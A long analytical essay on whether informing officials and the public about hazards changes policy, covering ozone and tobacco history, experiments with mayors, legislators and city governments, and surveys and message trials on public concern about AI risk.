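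European governments had access to the same papers, but for years most of them settled for voluntary codes and modest limits. The European public was fairly indifferent to the ozone layer, and European producers sold large amounts of CFCs for sprays and for export. The British government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the world's largest producers. Europe differed from the United States in both public concern and commercial interests, so the comparison can't show which mattered more, but it does show that publishing the science was not enough.

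The United States might well have done no better if CFC-free deodorants had cost three times as much, if hundreds of small firms had made CFCs, or if DuPont had expected a foreign rival to win the market for substitutes. Climate change is harder in nearly all these respects, because fossil fuels are central to daily life and many industries stand to lose from giving them up.

Commercial interests mostly opposed regulation of cigarettes. Manufacturers had no safer product that would earn as much, and they fought the evidence for half a century. But 58% of American adults did not smoke in 1965, and non-smokers could vote for a cigarette tax they would never pay. The revenue gave legislators another reason to support the tax. If nine in ten adults had smoked, or if manufacturers had kept the science in dispute for another thirty years, the surgeon general's report could have led to little more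 than a warning label.

The two histories suggest that information can protect people indirectly. It may change little behaviour by itself, but it can persuade enough voters, officials and companies to make or accept a rule, which then changes what everyone does. In the invented county, suppose that only 150 of the 1,000 householders who got the radon letter fitted a fan, but that the letter convinced most of the 1,000 that builders should have to fit one in every new house. A county rule requiring this would protect families who never saw the letter. A trial that counted only the fans fitted by those 1,000 householders would miss this effect.

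The route from hazard information to law is slow and unreliable. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's paper and the treaty, and 37 between the cancer studies of 1950 and Aspen's restaurant ban. Dialogue Earth cites a study of 36 policies in which Congress acted as the public wished only about half the time. Public opposition to a measure had more influence than public support.

Once a rule is in place, however, it no longer depends on anyone understanding the hazard. On the day the spray ban began, the EPA said that shoppers might not notice any difference in their favourite products.

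## Mayors, legislators and officials given research findings

Experiments with local governments can test how much the science itself influences officials, which the history of spray cans can't show. Brazil has 5,570 municipalities, each run by an elected mayor with wide powers, so researchers can give research findings to some mayors and not others, then compare what their governments do.

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports such a trial, held in late 2016 at a convention for mayors about to start a four-year term. The researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors, all from municipalities with 5,000 to 100,000 people, and invited them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A Brazilian instructor explained what the letters contain and how well they had worked in trials. In Peru, for example, a simple reminder had increased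 tax compliance by 10%, and one adding that most people pay on time had increased it by 20%. Every mayor who came took home a short printed summary.

Of the invited mayors, 37.9% attended the session. Many of the others probably preferred to meet fellow politicians, and some never got the invitation because the organisers had old contact details. Interviewers phoned mayors and tax officials 15 to 24 months later to ask whether their municipality sent reminders. The interviewers did not know which mayors had been invited. About 32% of municipalities in the uninvited group sent reminders, and the researchers estimate that attending the session raised this share by 10.3 percentage points.

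### The effect of inviting a mayor

As with the county's radon letter, an organiser needs to know the effect of offering the session. That effect is about 4 percentage points, which is the 10.3-point effect of attending multiplied by the 37.9% attendance rate. If the organiser invited 1,000 mayors, about 379 would attend. About 317 of the 1,000 municipalities would have sent reminders anyway, and the invitations would add about 39 more.

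The researchers attributed the whole difference between the invited and uninvited groups to the 37.9% who attended. This assumes that the invitation had no effect on those who didn't attend. The researchers later emailed the absentees a link to the summary, but few opened it.

The estimate is also imprecise. The true effect of attending could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 21 points, which means zero to 8 points for being invited. Still, 4 points would be a good result for a short talk and a leaflet.

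The session left officials slightly better informed. The instructor had given 12% as the typical effect of a reminder. More than a year later, uninvited officials misjudged this figure by an average of 7 percentage points, and attending reduced the error by about 1.4 points. Tax officials who had not attended the convention also became more accurate, so some mayors must have passed on what they had learned.

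However, the trial can't show that the research findings changed the policy. A mayor may have acted because the idea of sending reminders was new to her, or because an organisation she trusted seemed to recommend them. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed a group of mayors who heard the recommendation without the evidence.

Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters partly because they are cheap, easy to send and not obviously controversial. The letters also bring in money, which Brazilian mayors badly wanted during a fiscal crisis, so mayors had little reason to reject the policy.

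### How far officials believed the research

In a companion experiment, the same team tested whether research changes officials' minds. They asked 764 municipal officials, about half of them mayors, to estimate how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. Most of the officials then learned the result of a trial in Jamaica, Colombia or the United States, and estimated again.

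The officials wanted the information. Each started with 100 lottery tickets for a trip to the United States, and on average they were willing to give up 45, worth roughly $36, to learn what a single study had found. They then gave about two thirds of the weight to their earlier opinion and one third to the study. An official who expected a gain of 0.4 standard deviations and learned that a study had found 0.1 would typically lower that estimate to 0.3.

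About 28% of the officials did not change their estimates. Another 15% moved away from the study's result, and 13% moved past it. Some of this comes from the answer scale, which allowed only steps of 0.1 and so hid small changes and exaggerated others. But the tablet checked that participants had registered the result, so inattention can't explain all of the 28%.

The officials gave more weight to large studies than to small ones, but the difference was smaller than statistical theory recommends. They did not favour results that confirmed what they already thought. Officials whose opinion of the programmes improved were also willing to pay more for advice on running one. This suggests they were interested in acting, but the researchers did not check whether anyone set up a programme.

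### Briefings from a staffer and from lobbyists

A legislator can't adopt a policy alone, as a mayor often can, but she can cosponsor a bill, adding her name as a public supporter. Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, tested whether information makes legislators more likely to do this. He worked as an intern for a bipartisan group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs in an unnamed southern US state. He briefed 76 members of the lower house, nearly all in person, each on four bills chosen at random from a list of sixteen. He explained the existing law, what the bill would change and what it would cost, and took no position on whether it should pass.

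Legislators cosponsored 8.1% of bills when they had no briefing and 13.5% when they had one, an increase of more than 60% from a low base. The 304 briefings were followed by 41 cosponsorships, when about 25 would have been expected without them. That is about one extra cosponsorship for every 19 briefings.

On one bill, which contained a serious drafting error, the briefings reduced support instead of raising it. About 93% of the legislators who weren't briefed on the bill voted for it, compared with about 76% of those who were. Zelizer cautions that this is only one bill and that he picked it out after the fact. But the result suggests that the legislators were listening to what he told them, since a friendly visit alone should have made them more supportive.

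The briefings mainly influenced legislators who were already inclined to agree. Zelizer measured this inclination by how often a legislator had cosponsored other bills by the same sponsor. Briefings raised cosponsorship from about 5% to 11% among legislators with an average record of supporting the sponsor, but made little difference among those who rarely did. Information can therefore divide a legislature further by helping members find the bills they were likely to favour anyway.

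The setting was also unusually favourable. The legislators worked part-time with few staff, and none of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans. Only one of the six bills that reached a vote drew any opposing votes. Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's position on a famous and bitterly contested law.

Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, tested whether it matters who gives the briefing. In the same legislature a year later, they randomly assigned 29 legislators to the staffer and 24 to a citizen advocate, a disabled veteran who had once been an intern there and knew many of the members. Both gave the same information about veterans' bills, face to face. Legislators who met with the staffer cosponsored more bills than those who had no briefing, but legislators who met with the advocate did not.

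The raw gap between the staffer's group and the group with no briefing was more than 10 percentage points, but by chance he had received more than his share of two bills that were already popular. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated his effect at 4 points, or about five extra cosponsorships across 29 legislators with four bills each.

The experiment also had only one staffer and one advocate, who may have differed in charm or skill as well as position. Zelizer had given the earlier briefings himself, and the later experiment involved the same staffer, so the more persuasive speaker, the staffer, was apparently one of the researchers. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that legislators discount facts from someone who wants their vote, though the idea is plausible and fits the vaccine trials in which the speaker mattered as well as the message.

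In the other three experiments, professional lobbyists for colleges and universities in a north-eastern state sent legislators research on student aid and building grants, and the researchers counted how many legislators then tweeted in support. The information had no detectable effect, but hardly any legislators tweeted whether or not they received it, and in one experiment nobody did. If the emails made legislators somewhat more favourable without prompting them to tweet, this measure would have missed it.

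Lobbyists may also do most of their work earlier, by helping to write a bill or winning over a committee chair, but these experiments began after the bills existed. Camp and colleagues cite another experiment in which lobbyists gained legislators' public support by taking their staff to dinner, but not by meeting them in the capitol.

### Votes and wording

The clearest change in how legislators voted came from information about their constituents' opinions. In 2008 the political scientists Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals. They sent a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. These legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wished.

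A vote matters more as an outcome than a tweet or a cosponsorship. But legislators learned from the survey results what would please voters, not whether the spending would do any good. A legislator who wants to be re-elected can obviously use this information, but she may have no such use for a report on the causes of lung cancer unless her voters also care about it.

*Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla, 2018) found in a later field experiment that most state legislators did not care about learning public opinion. This is compatible with the earlier result, since politicians may act on figures they are given but make no effort to find them.

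Legislators can also pass information on to colleagues. Coppock (2015) reanalysed the New Mexico experiment in *Information Spillovers* to allow for this, and Zelizer reports that Coppock found no consequential influence between like-minded colleagues. In Zelizer's own data, however, legislators who shared an office with someone he had briefed also became more supportive, and this effect was nearly 80% as large as that of a direct briefing. If that is typical of close colleagues, simply comparing briefed and unbriefed legislators will understate a briefing's effect.

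Other trials have measured whether politicians refer to research. The Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a Penn State University programme, asks congressional staff what they are working on and connects them with researchers who study it. Its founders randomly assigned 96 congressional offices to receive this help or not. According to Penn State's *Connecting researchers and legislators can lead to policies that reflect scientific evidence*, the offices that received help introduced 23% more bills that referred to research. Their staff also placed a somewhat higher value on research as a way of understanding problems.

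The programme's founders acknowledge in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (*Issues in Science and Technology*) that these offices were no more likely to introduce bills about children and families, the programme's subject. The help seems to have changed how offices wrote their bills more than which subjects they chose.

If a bill restricts grants to programmes that have succeeded in trials, the phrase "evidence-based" may decide where the money goes. But a legislator's office can also add the phrase to a bill it would have introduced anyway, and most bills never become law. Counting uses of the phrase can't distinguish between these possibilities.

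*SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger trial with the same problem. During the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers emailed up to 75 short summaries to three quarters of about 4,000 state legislators who sat on health committees. These legislators published 24% more social media posts that used research language about COVID-19. The researchers found the posts by searching for phrases such as "data shows", which legislators may use because they have read the data or because it makes an opinion they already held sound more impressive.

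### Cities that ran trials and did not use the results

If officials mainly lack information, they will adopt a policy once their own tests show that it works. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials in 30 US cities to see whether officials had adopted the policies that worked. City departments ran the trials between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that began inside the British government. Each trial tested a nudge, a small change meant to steer people without forcing them, such as a simpler letter about unpaid traffic fines.

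These officials had nearly all the information they could want. They had helped design the trials, the results came from their own residents, and the changes were cheap and already had political approval. Two to six years later, the cities were using the nudge in only 27% of cases.

| Trials | Share in which the city adopted the nudge |
|---|---|
| All 73 trials | 27% |
| Nudge seemed to make things worse | 25% |
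| Nudge seemed to help, but chance could explain it | 25% |
| Nudge clearly helped | 30% |
| City's contact for the trial had since left | 19% |
| City's contact still worked there | 33% |
| City had not sent this kind of message before | 12% |
| City already sent this kind of message | 67% |

The trial results hardly affected adoption. Cities adopted the nudges with the largest effects more often than those with the smallest (38% compared with 17%), but with so few trials this difference could be chance. Whether the city already sent the message mattered far more. Adoption was 55 percentage points higher in cities that did than in cities that did not, while the academics and nudge specialists surveyed by DellaVigna and colleagues had predicted a gap of 11 points.

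The researchers attribute this to organisational inertia. If a city already posts a monthly letter about unpaid fines, someone is already responsible for sending it, and adopting the nudge only means changing the text. To keep sending a new letter introduced by the trial, the city has to find staff, a budget line and a mailing list. Nearly all the cities that dropped a new message sent nothing in its place.

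The cost of paper and postage doesn't seem to be the obstacle, because the gap was similar for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send. Differences in how well cities are run don't explain the gap either, since it also appeared between trials within a single city. In the invented county, a line about radon on the annual tax bill would probably still be there in five years, while a separate radon letter might stop when the employee who championed it changed jobs.

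DellaVigna and colleagues surveyed staff in cities that had tested a successful nudge but not adopted it, along with officials from other cities, and asked what would help them most. Both groups said their leaders needed to make it a priority. They rated stronger evidence and simple reminders as the least helpful of the seven options.

If the cities had adopted every nudge that worked, they would have improved the outcomes they cared about, such as the share of bills paid on time, by an average of 2.7 percentage points, instead of the roughly 0.9 points they achieved.

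The Brazilian trial seems more encouraging, but it may partly fit the same pattern. When DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed its data, they estimated that the session had persuaded more mayors in municipalities that already sent taxpayers some kind of message, though they note that the figures could be interpreted differently. Even a policymaker's decision to act on evidence may not be enough, because, as Agte, Morales and colleagues point out, carrying out the policy often depends on front-line staff.

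### What officials look for in evidence

Officials may also want different information from the kind researchers usually provide. For *What policymakers want* (2026), Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos surveyed 1,713 US local government employees in November 2025. The employees saw pairs of invented programmes to reduce evictions, youth crime or staff burnout, with fifteen details of each varied at random, and said which, if either, they would recommend.

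| Change in the description | Change in the share recommending the programme |
|---|---|
| A large effect instead of none | +28 points |
| Favourable instead of unfavourable politics | +8.9 points |
| Low cost instead of high | +5.7 points |
| Fits existing processes instead of needing new ones | +5.4 points |
| Statistically significant result instead of not | +4.2 points |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | +3.2 points |
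| Randomised experiment instead of a focus group | +2.2 points |

The last figure is small enough to be due to chance. The employees trusted a focus group about as much as an experiment, although a guided discussion is a very poor way to measure whether a programme reduced evictions. They also assumed that a study was better conducted when it reported a large effect. Spohn and colleagues note that earlier work, including a 2025 study of US state governments by Xu and colleagues, also found that signs of rigour have little influence.

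A weak study with a dramatic result could influence officials more than a strong study with a modest one, which would help an industry that wants to keep a hazard in dispute. Research documents also often omit the details that officials use. Among nearly 16,000 of them, fewer than 12% discussed the political context and only about 30% gave a cost.

The survey is limited because only 0.7% of the people who received the email took part, only 2.5% of those held elected office, and their choices concerned an imaginary city. In the survey, employees strongly preferred programmes that worked, but the real cities adopted nudges that had seemed to do harm almost as often as nudges that had clearly helped. Officials may have an intention–behaviour gap of their own, though the two studies involved different people and different kinds of policy.

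Elected politicians have an extra reason to resist unwelcome facts, because they have taken positions in public. Spohn and colleagues cite research on motivated reasoning among politicians, including Christensen and Moynihan (2024), who found that politicians resist attempts to correct their biases more than the general public does. Penn State reports that its researchers believe lawmakers sometimes cherry-pick statistics on polarising subjects such as climate change, health care and taxes.

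Hjort and colleagues found little sign of such bias in Brazil, but they asked about preschool programmes, on which few mayors had probably staked their reputations. The results don't conflict if politicians are open-minded about most subjects and defensive about a few. They are likely to be defensive about a hazard with a powerful industry behind it.

Some evidence suggests that discussion can soften party loyalties. In another of Zelizer's experiments, a bipartisan group of new legislators discussed randomly chosen bills at its meetings. The discussions raised support for the bills, most of all among legislators from the party opposed to the sponsor's. But these bills, too, were fairly uncontroversial, so nobody had much to lose by agreeing.

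### Which decisions moved

Most of the decisions that information changed were cheap and uncontroversial, and officials could usually make them alone. A mayor can order reminder letters, a city department can reword a form, and a legislator can sign a colleague's bill to help veterans. The main exception is the votes in New Mexico, where the information was about what voters wanted.

There is little direct evidence on whether information can persuade officials to make costly or unpopular decisions, because researchers have seldom tested it. Hjort and colleagues chose an easy policy, and Zelizer kept to subjects with bipartisan support because he did not want to influence contested laws. Politicians might not have agreed to take part otherwise. The American cities give some reason for pessimism, since inertia kept them from adopting most of the nudges even when nobody opposed them.

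Changing one person's mind is also rarely enough to pass a law. In the legislature where Zelizer worked, a bill needs 50 of the 99 votes in the lower house. If briefing every member raised votes for a bill by 5.4 percentage points, as much as his briefings raised cosponsorship, the bill would gain about five votes. That would be enough to pass a bill that already had 45 votes, but not one that had 30.

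## Telling the public about AI risk

Legislators in New Mexico changed their votes when they learned what their constituents wanted. Informing the public about the risks of artificial intelligence could influence lawmakers in the same way, if it changes what people want and they make that known. These risks range from lost jobs and invasions of privacy to human extinction, which some researchers fear could happen if AI systems more capable than people escape human control.

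### What people already think

Most people don't need persuading that AI is a cause for concern. Diffusion's *UK Compass* reports a 2026 survey of 2,774 UK adults in which 69% were concerned about AI, 19% were excited, and 65% thought it was developing too fast. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report*, on the same poll, reports that 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe. Respondents also chose safety over economic opportunity, which is stronger evidence than support for safety in the abstract. Americans seem to feel the same. In October 2025, 80% told Gallup that they wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly.

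British women are especially doubtful about AI. In *More fear than hope*, Simperl (2026) reports that 18% of them think AI is positive for humanity, compared with 30% of men. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports that 42% of 2,055 UK adults surveyed in June 2026 said they deliberately limit their use of AI, largely because of worries about privacy and security. Limiting their use may well protect their data, but it doesn't reduce the risk of human extinction from AI.

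*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. When asked how systems such as ChatGPT operate, only 24% chose the correct answer, that they use prediction techniques. With three options, random guessing would have produced about 33%. About two thirds of the same people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. So the public is concerned about AI despite knowing little about how it works, and teaching people about prediction techniques would not obviously change their minds about jobs.

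People also rank AI low among their priorities. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, who considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Politicians can safely ignore a worry that voters rank so low.

Wilson argues for more public outreach and cites a 2023 American survey in which 22% of people thought extinction from AI within 50 years was moderately likely. Wilson reasons that at least 22% should therefore worry about it a lot. But people often accept that something is dangerous without dwelling on it. For example, most drivers who text at the wheel say that doing so is very dangerous.

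### Changing beliefs at a Harvard lecture

In March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard with Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of the 89 people who filled in a survey both before and after the event.

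Respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

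This is what one would expect if information mainly affects people who lack it. But the survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when people the talk had impressed might well have decided that they had known little beforehand.

The survey also had no control group. Little else can have changed people's minds within an hour or so, but they may have felt some pressure, even in an anonymous survey, to agree with a speaker they had just heard. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unconvinced. Having a second audience hear an equally capable sceptic would have helped show whether people were responding to the arguments or would have agreed with any good speaker.

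People who attend a lecture on extinction are also unusual. Before this one began, 93% of the 89 people already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Afterwards 96% agreed, an increase of only two people. The share who agreed strongly rose more, from 73% to 85%.

The information deficit model assumes that information brings the public closer to the experts, but this talk may have moved the Harvard audience further from them. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5% and an average of 16%. The audience's estimates started far above those figures and then rose. The comparison is rough, because the researchers' question did not assume that companies would go ahead unimpeded, and many researchers may have become more worried since 2023. It also doesn't show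 that the talk misled anyone. Experts agree that smoking causes cancer but disagree about how likely AI is to cause extinction, so a talk on AI risk conveys the views of only some experts.

Kestin and Soares did not record what anyone did afterwards, but a study of a climate campaign did measure political action. CAST's *How the People's Emergency Briefing turns environmental concern into civic action* (2026) reports that each extra local screening of a film about the climate and nature was associated with 17% higher weekly odds that the area's MP signed the campaign's call. Places with more screenings presumably also have more campaigners, who may have lobbied the MP anyway.

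### Changing what people want from government

Information has also shifted opinions about policy. Margalit and Raviv (2026) followed more than 1,500 workers and found that facts changed their views on the government's use of AI, while direct experience of AI hardly did. Perhaps few of them had thought about the subject before, which would make their views easier to influence.

In an online experiment by Brodeur, negative messages about AI's energy use raised support for regulation and lowered support for government subsidies. The messages had similar effects whether they came from a scientist or a journalist. This is consistent with the vaccine trials in which the speaker mattered, since most readers probably have no special tie to either profession.

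Battiston and colleagues tested arguments rather than bare facts. They randomly assigned people to read one of three short statements by an invented politician, or none. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain and promised to do both. Readers had to answer questions about their statement correctly before continuing, so the statements probably had larger effects than a real speech would.

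The table shows the changes in percentage points, compared with people who read no statement.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a concern | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear effect |

The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene to about 71%, from 64% among people given no statement. The statements' effects did not differ reliably between people who knew little about AI and people who knew more, or between people with different political views. The statements mostly moved people who had leaned the other way, which brought opinions closer together. In late 2024, AI apparently did not yet divide Americans by party the way climate change does.

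The statements differed less in how they affected people's choices of specific policies. All three, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulating technology companies, redistributing income and paying for education. Reading anything about AI may have prompted people to think about what government could do. In a follow-up survey of 2,991 participants a couple of months later, the groups no longer differed in what they wanted.

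The researchers measured people's knowledge and their general beliefs about AI and jobs only before showing them the statements, so the experiment can't show whether the statements changed either. Afterwards, they asked how likely people thought they were to lose their own job to technology, and found no reliable difference between the groups. So the pessimistic statement made people want the government to do more without making them feel noticeably more at risk.

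### Which dangers make people willing to act

Campaigners disagree about whether to warn the public of extinction or of dangers to their everyday lives. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaigning and policy organisations, argue that extinction warnings fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate to a danger without precedent. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while those about extinction did worst in every demographic group.

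The result Trippenbach and colleagues report may be right even if their explanation is wrong. Their claim that people shut out messages about death is hard to reconcile with the finding by Tannenbaum and colleagues that fear appeals did not backfire. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, as a success in mobilising the public. They explain that its viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. This reasonably defends the idea that people need something familiar to relate to, but in citing the film they also concede that a film full of death can mobilise people.

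Weak efficacy beliefs could also explain the result. A mother who reads that AI companions harm teenagers can check her son's phone, but if she reads that AI may kill everyone, she may believe it and still not know what to do.

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a larger test in March 2026. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab's funding request on Manifund, describes a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who act. The lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms, then measured their willingness to act. It had preregistered the trial, committing in advance to a plan for analysing the results. On the lab's index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score.

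A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index scores each harm relative to the most mobilising one. If so, the 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act, or that readers of the environmental text were seven times as willing. The underlying difference could be only a few percentage points. The ranking is still decent evidence against leading with extinction, especially since it also came last in the other test. The results are less consistent on what to say instead. Jobs came near the top in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues but well below the environment in the lab's test.

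The lab found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and that people were more willing to act on present harms and out of concern for others. Anger may not have caused the action, though, because the trial randomised what people read, not how angry they felt, and people who get angry about AI companies may already be more politically active.

A harm that hasn't happened yet can still hold people's attention. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study of risk perception in which an invented story about an identifiable future victim of an AI-designed nerve agent was more compelling than any of the stories taken from real news reports. Extinction messages may therefore do badly partly because they describe a threat to everyone rather than to a particular person. But a reader moved by one person's poisoning may want tighter control of chemicals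 without forming a new opinion about whether AI could escape human control.

Some critics also worry that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi tested this on about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain and found that extinction stories made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. A separate objection is that these stories may rouse few people.

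The best message also depends on what campaigners want people to demand. Suppose a leaflet about water use persuades 100 people to write to their MP and one about extinction persuades 20. If the 100 ask for and get limits on water use, AI will be no less likely to escape human control. Those who favour messages about concrete harms reply that independent testing, incident reporting and outside oversight would help with both kinds of danger. They may be right about testing, but campaigners would still need to persuade people to ask for it.

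### How many people sign

Battiston and colleagues also offered participants a choice of three Change.org petitions, one optimistic, one pessimistic and one balanced, to match the politician's statements. Of the people who had read no statement, 45% said they would sign a petition.

The optimistic and balanced statements lowered this share by about three points. The pessimistic one made no clear difference, although it had increased support for government intervention the most. According to the paper's subtitle, politicising AI "reduces mobilization potential". That holds for the optimistic and balanced statements, but the experiment gives no good evidence that it holds for pessimistic ones.

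Across all the groups, almost 43% said they would sign the petition, and about 3% did. Of the roughly 4,900 people who said they would sign, about 340 did, or one in fourteen. The survey company allowed the link to the petition only at the end of the questionnaire, and signing meant visiting another website and giving one's name publicly. These small obstacles seem to have stopped nearly everybody.

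The experiment can't show whether any statement led more people to sign, because the researchers could not link the signatures to what the signers had read. They calculate that 3% would amount to 6.8 million signatures in the United States, but collecting them would require showing the petition to every American adult at the end of a survey about AI.

In the Social Change Lab trial, more than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, compared with 3% in the other experiment. The two experiments differed in country, date, petition and procedure, so it's unclear which of these explains the gap. The Social Change Lab figure also combines participants who read about different harms, and many of them might have signed without reading anything. But interventions can clearly change how many people sign, since conversations with AI models raised signing rates by about 20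 percentage points in other experiments.

The lab's next message trial, which was about protest rights rather than AI, suggests what might help. In *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest*, Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues (2026) tested five kinds of message on 3,493 UK adults. All five made people's attitudes more favourable than an unrelated text did. Only the message that gave examples of successful protests made more people click through to a real petition or a tool for contacting their MP, and the increase was two percentage points. That message also had the smallest effect on attitudes, so a campaign that chose its message by polling people's opinions would have rejected it.

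### Protests against data centres

Those who think extinction is the wrong message often point to data centres, the warehouses full of computers that run AI systems. They argue that water and electricity bills move people in a way that extinction does not. PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction, drew about 300 people to a London march in February 2026, its biggest protest so far. Around the same time, a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures, and the project fell through.

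The comparison is unfair to the marchers because signing a petition takes a minute, while marching takes an afternoon and most people also have to pay a train fare. The Pennsylvania petition is also one success picked from a movement of more than 800 local groups, some of which must have done worse. A fair comparison would be between campaigns that used the same method, and would include the failures.

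Even if data centres draw bigger crowds, framing is only one possible reason. The building would be nearby, and nearness matters to people even when they know the danger. In Bangladesh, households with unsafe wells were much more likely to switch if a safe one was within 50 metres. Residents also have a clear target, with a named developer and a dated planning application. The marchers in London, by contrast, wanted several companies and governments to stop a worldwide race.

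Residents can also expect to influence the decision, because the local officials who make it need their votes. Ostarek and colleagues found that 73% of people in Britain think protest rarely or never makes a difference. Someone who believes that has little reason to march about extinction, however frightened she is, but she may still go to a council meeting where forty angry neighbours could change the result. Messages about successful protests worked, which fits this explanation.

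The Social Change Lab trial is better evidence about framing than the protests are, because it involved no local planning dispute and extinction still came last. Framing, or at least the choice of harm, therefore probably explains some of the difference in turnout. The trial can't show how much, and it doesn't separate the effect of the wording from that of the harm's timing, because environmental damage is happening now and extinction is not.

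A march about present harms with a national target would help to separate these explanations. Pull The Plug, a British campaign group, called one in London for 5 December 2026 over misinformation, surveillance, data centres and environmental damage. If turnout depends mainly on framing, the march should draw far more than 300 people. It should struggle as PauseAI did if people mainly need a local decision that they can influence. One march won't be conclusive, because turnout also depends on the organisers' money and contacts and on the weather. A cleaner test would be to send leaflets to households near a proposed data centre, half of them about water and half about extinction, and count how many people from each group came to the planning meeting.

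If nearness and influence matter more than framing, campaigners who warn of extinction could keep their message and change what they ask people to do. They might invite people to meet their own MP and ask whether the MP supports a specific bill, instead of asking them to help stop a global AI race.

The data-centre protests also can't show that people will act on AI risk in general. Many residents object to the noise, water use and electricity bills, and would presumably object to a noisy factory too. If the developer builds in the next county instead, these residents get what they wanted, but the same AI system will run there.

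## What lawmakers and AI companies did when they knew of AI risk

A state or national law on AI would apply beyond a single county, but only legislators can pass one. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, Schiff and Schiff tested what makes legislators pay attention to AI. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed webinar invitations to more than 7,300 US state legislative offices (*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, 2023).

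Some offices received expert information with fact sheets. Others received a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. A comparison group received only a description of the think tank and a link to its website. Half of the six versions stressed AI's economic and geopolitical importance, and the other half stressed its social and ethical effects.

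The researchers measured engagement by counting who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the plain description, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, so the two were about equally effective. The economic and ethical versions were also equally effective.

These are relative increases, so if 5 in 100 offices would respond to the plain description, 6.4 in 100 would respond to the expert information. Part of the gain may come from the links themselves, since a story about a wrongful arrest is more tempting to click on than an organisation's home page. Clicking a link also doesn't show how a lawmaker will vote, which the trial did not measure.

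Legislators in states that had not yet passed a law on AI responded more, as they would if they knew less and wanted to learn. But legislators in legislatures with plenty of staff and money also responded more, and Schiff and Schiff point out that this makes the legislators who most need information the hardest to reach. When they and a colleague sent a survey to 7,355 state legislators that December, 129 offices took part, less than 2%.

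### Briefings in the UK Parliament

ControlAI, a campaign group, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its staff brief lawmakers in person. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes starting without contacts in the British Parliament. She first looked for members interested in AI, which was slow, and then emailed members whether or not they had shown interest. She kept writing to those who did not reply, and ended each meeting by asking for an introduction to a colleague.

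Most of the parliamentarians she met knew little about AI beyond occasional use of ChatGPT, so they did lack information. In a typical 45-minute briefing, she showed them a 2023 statement warning that AI could cause human extinction and let them read the names of the scientists and company heads who had signed it, rather than beginning by asserting the risk herself. She then asked them to support ControlAI's own public statement, which cites the extinction warning and calls for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

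About one in three signed the statement. MPs and their staff had told the group that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". That prediction was wrong, although messages about extinction did worst in tests on the public. A lawmaker who can ask questions for 45 minutes may react differently from someone reading a short text on a screen, and signing a statement takes little effort.

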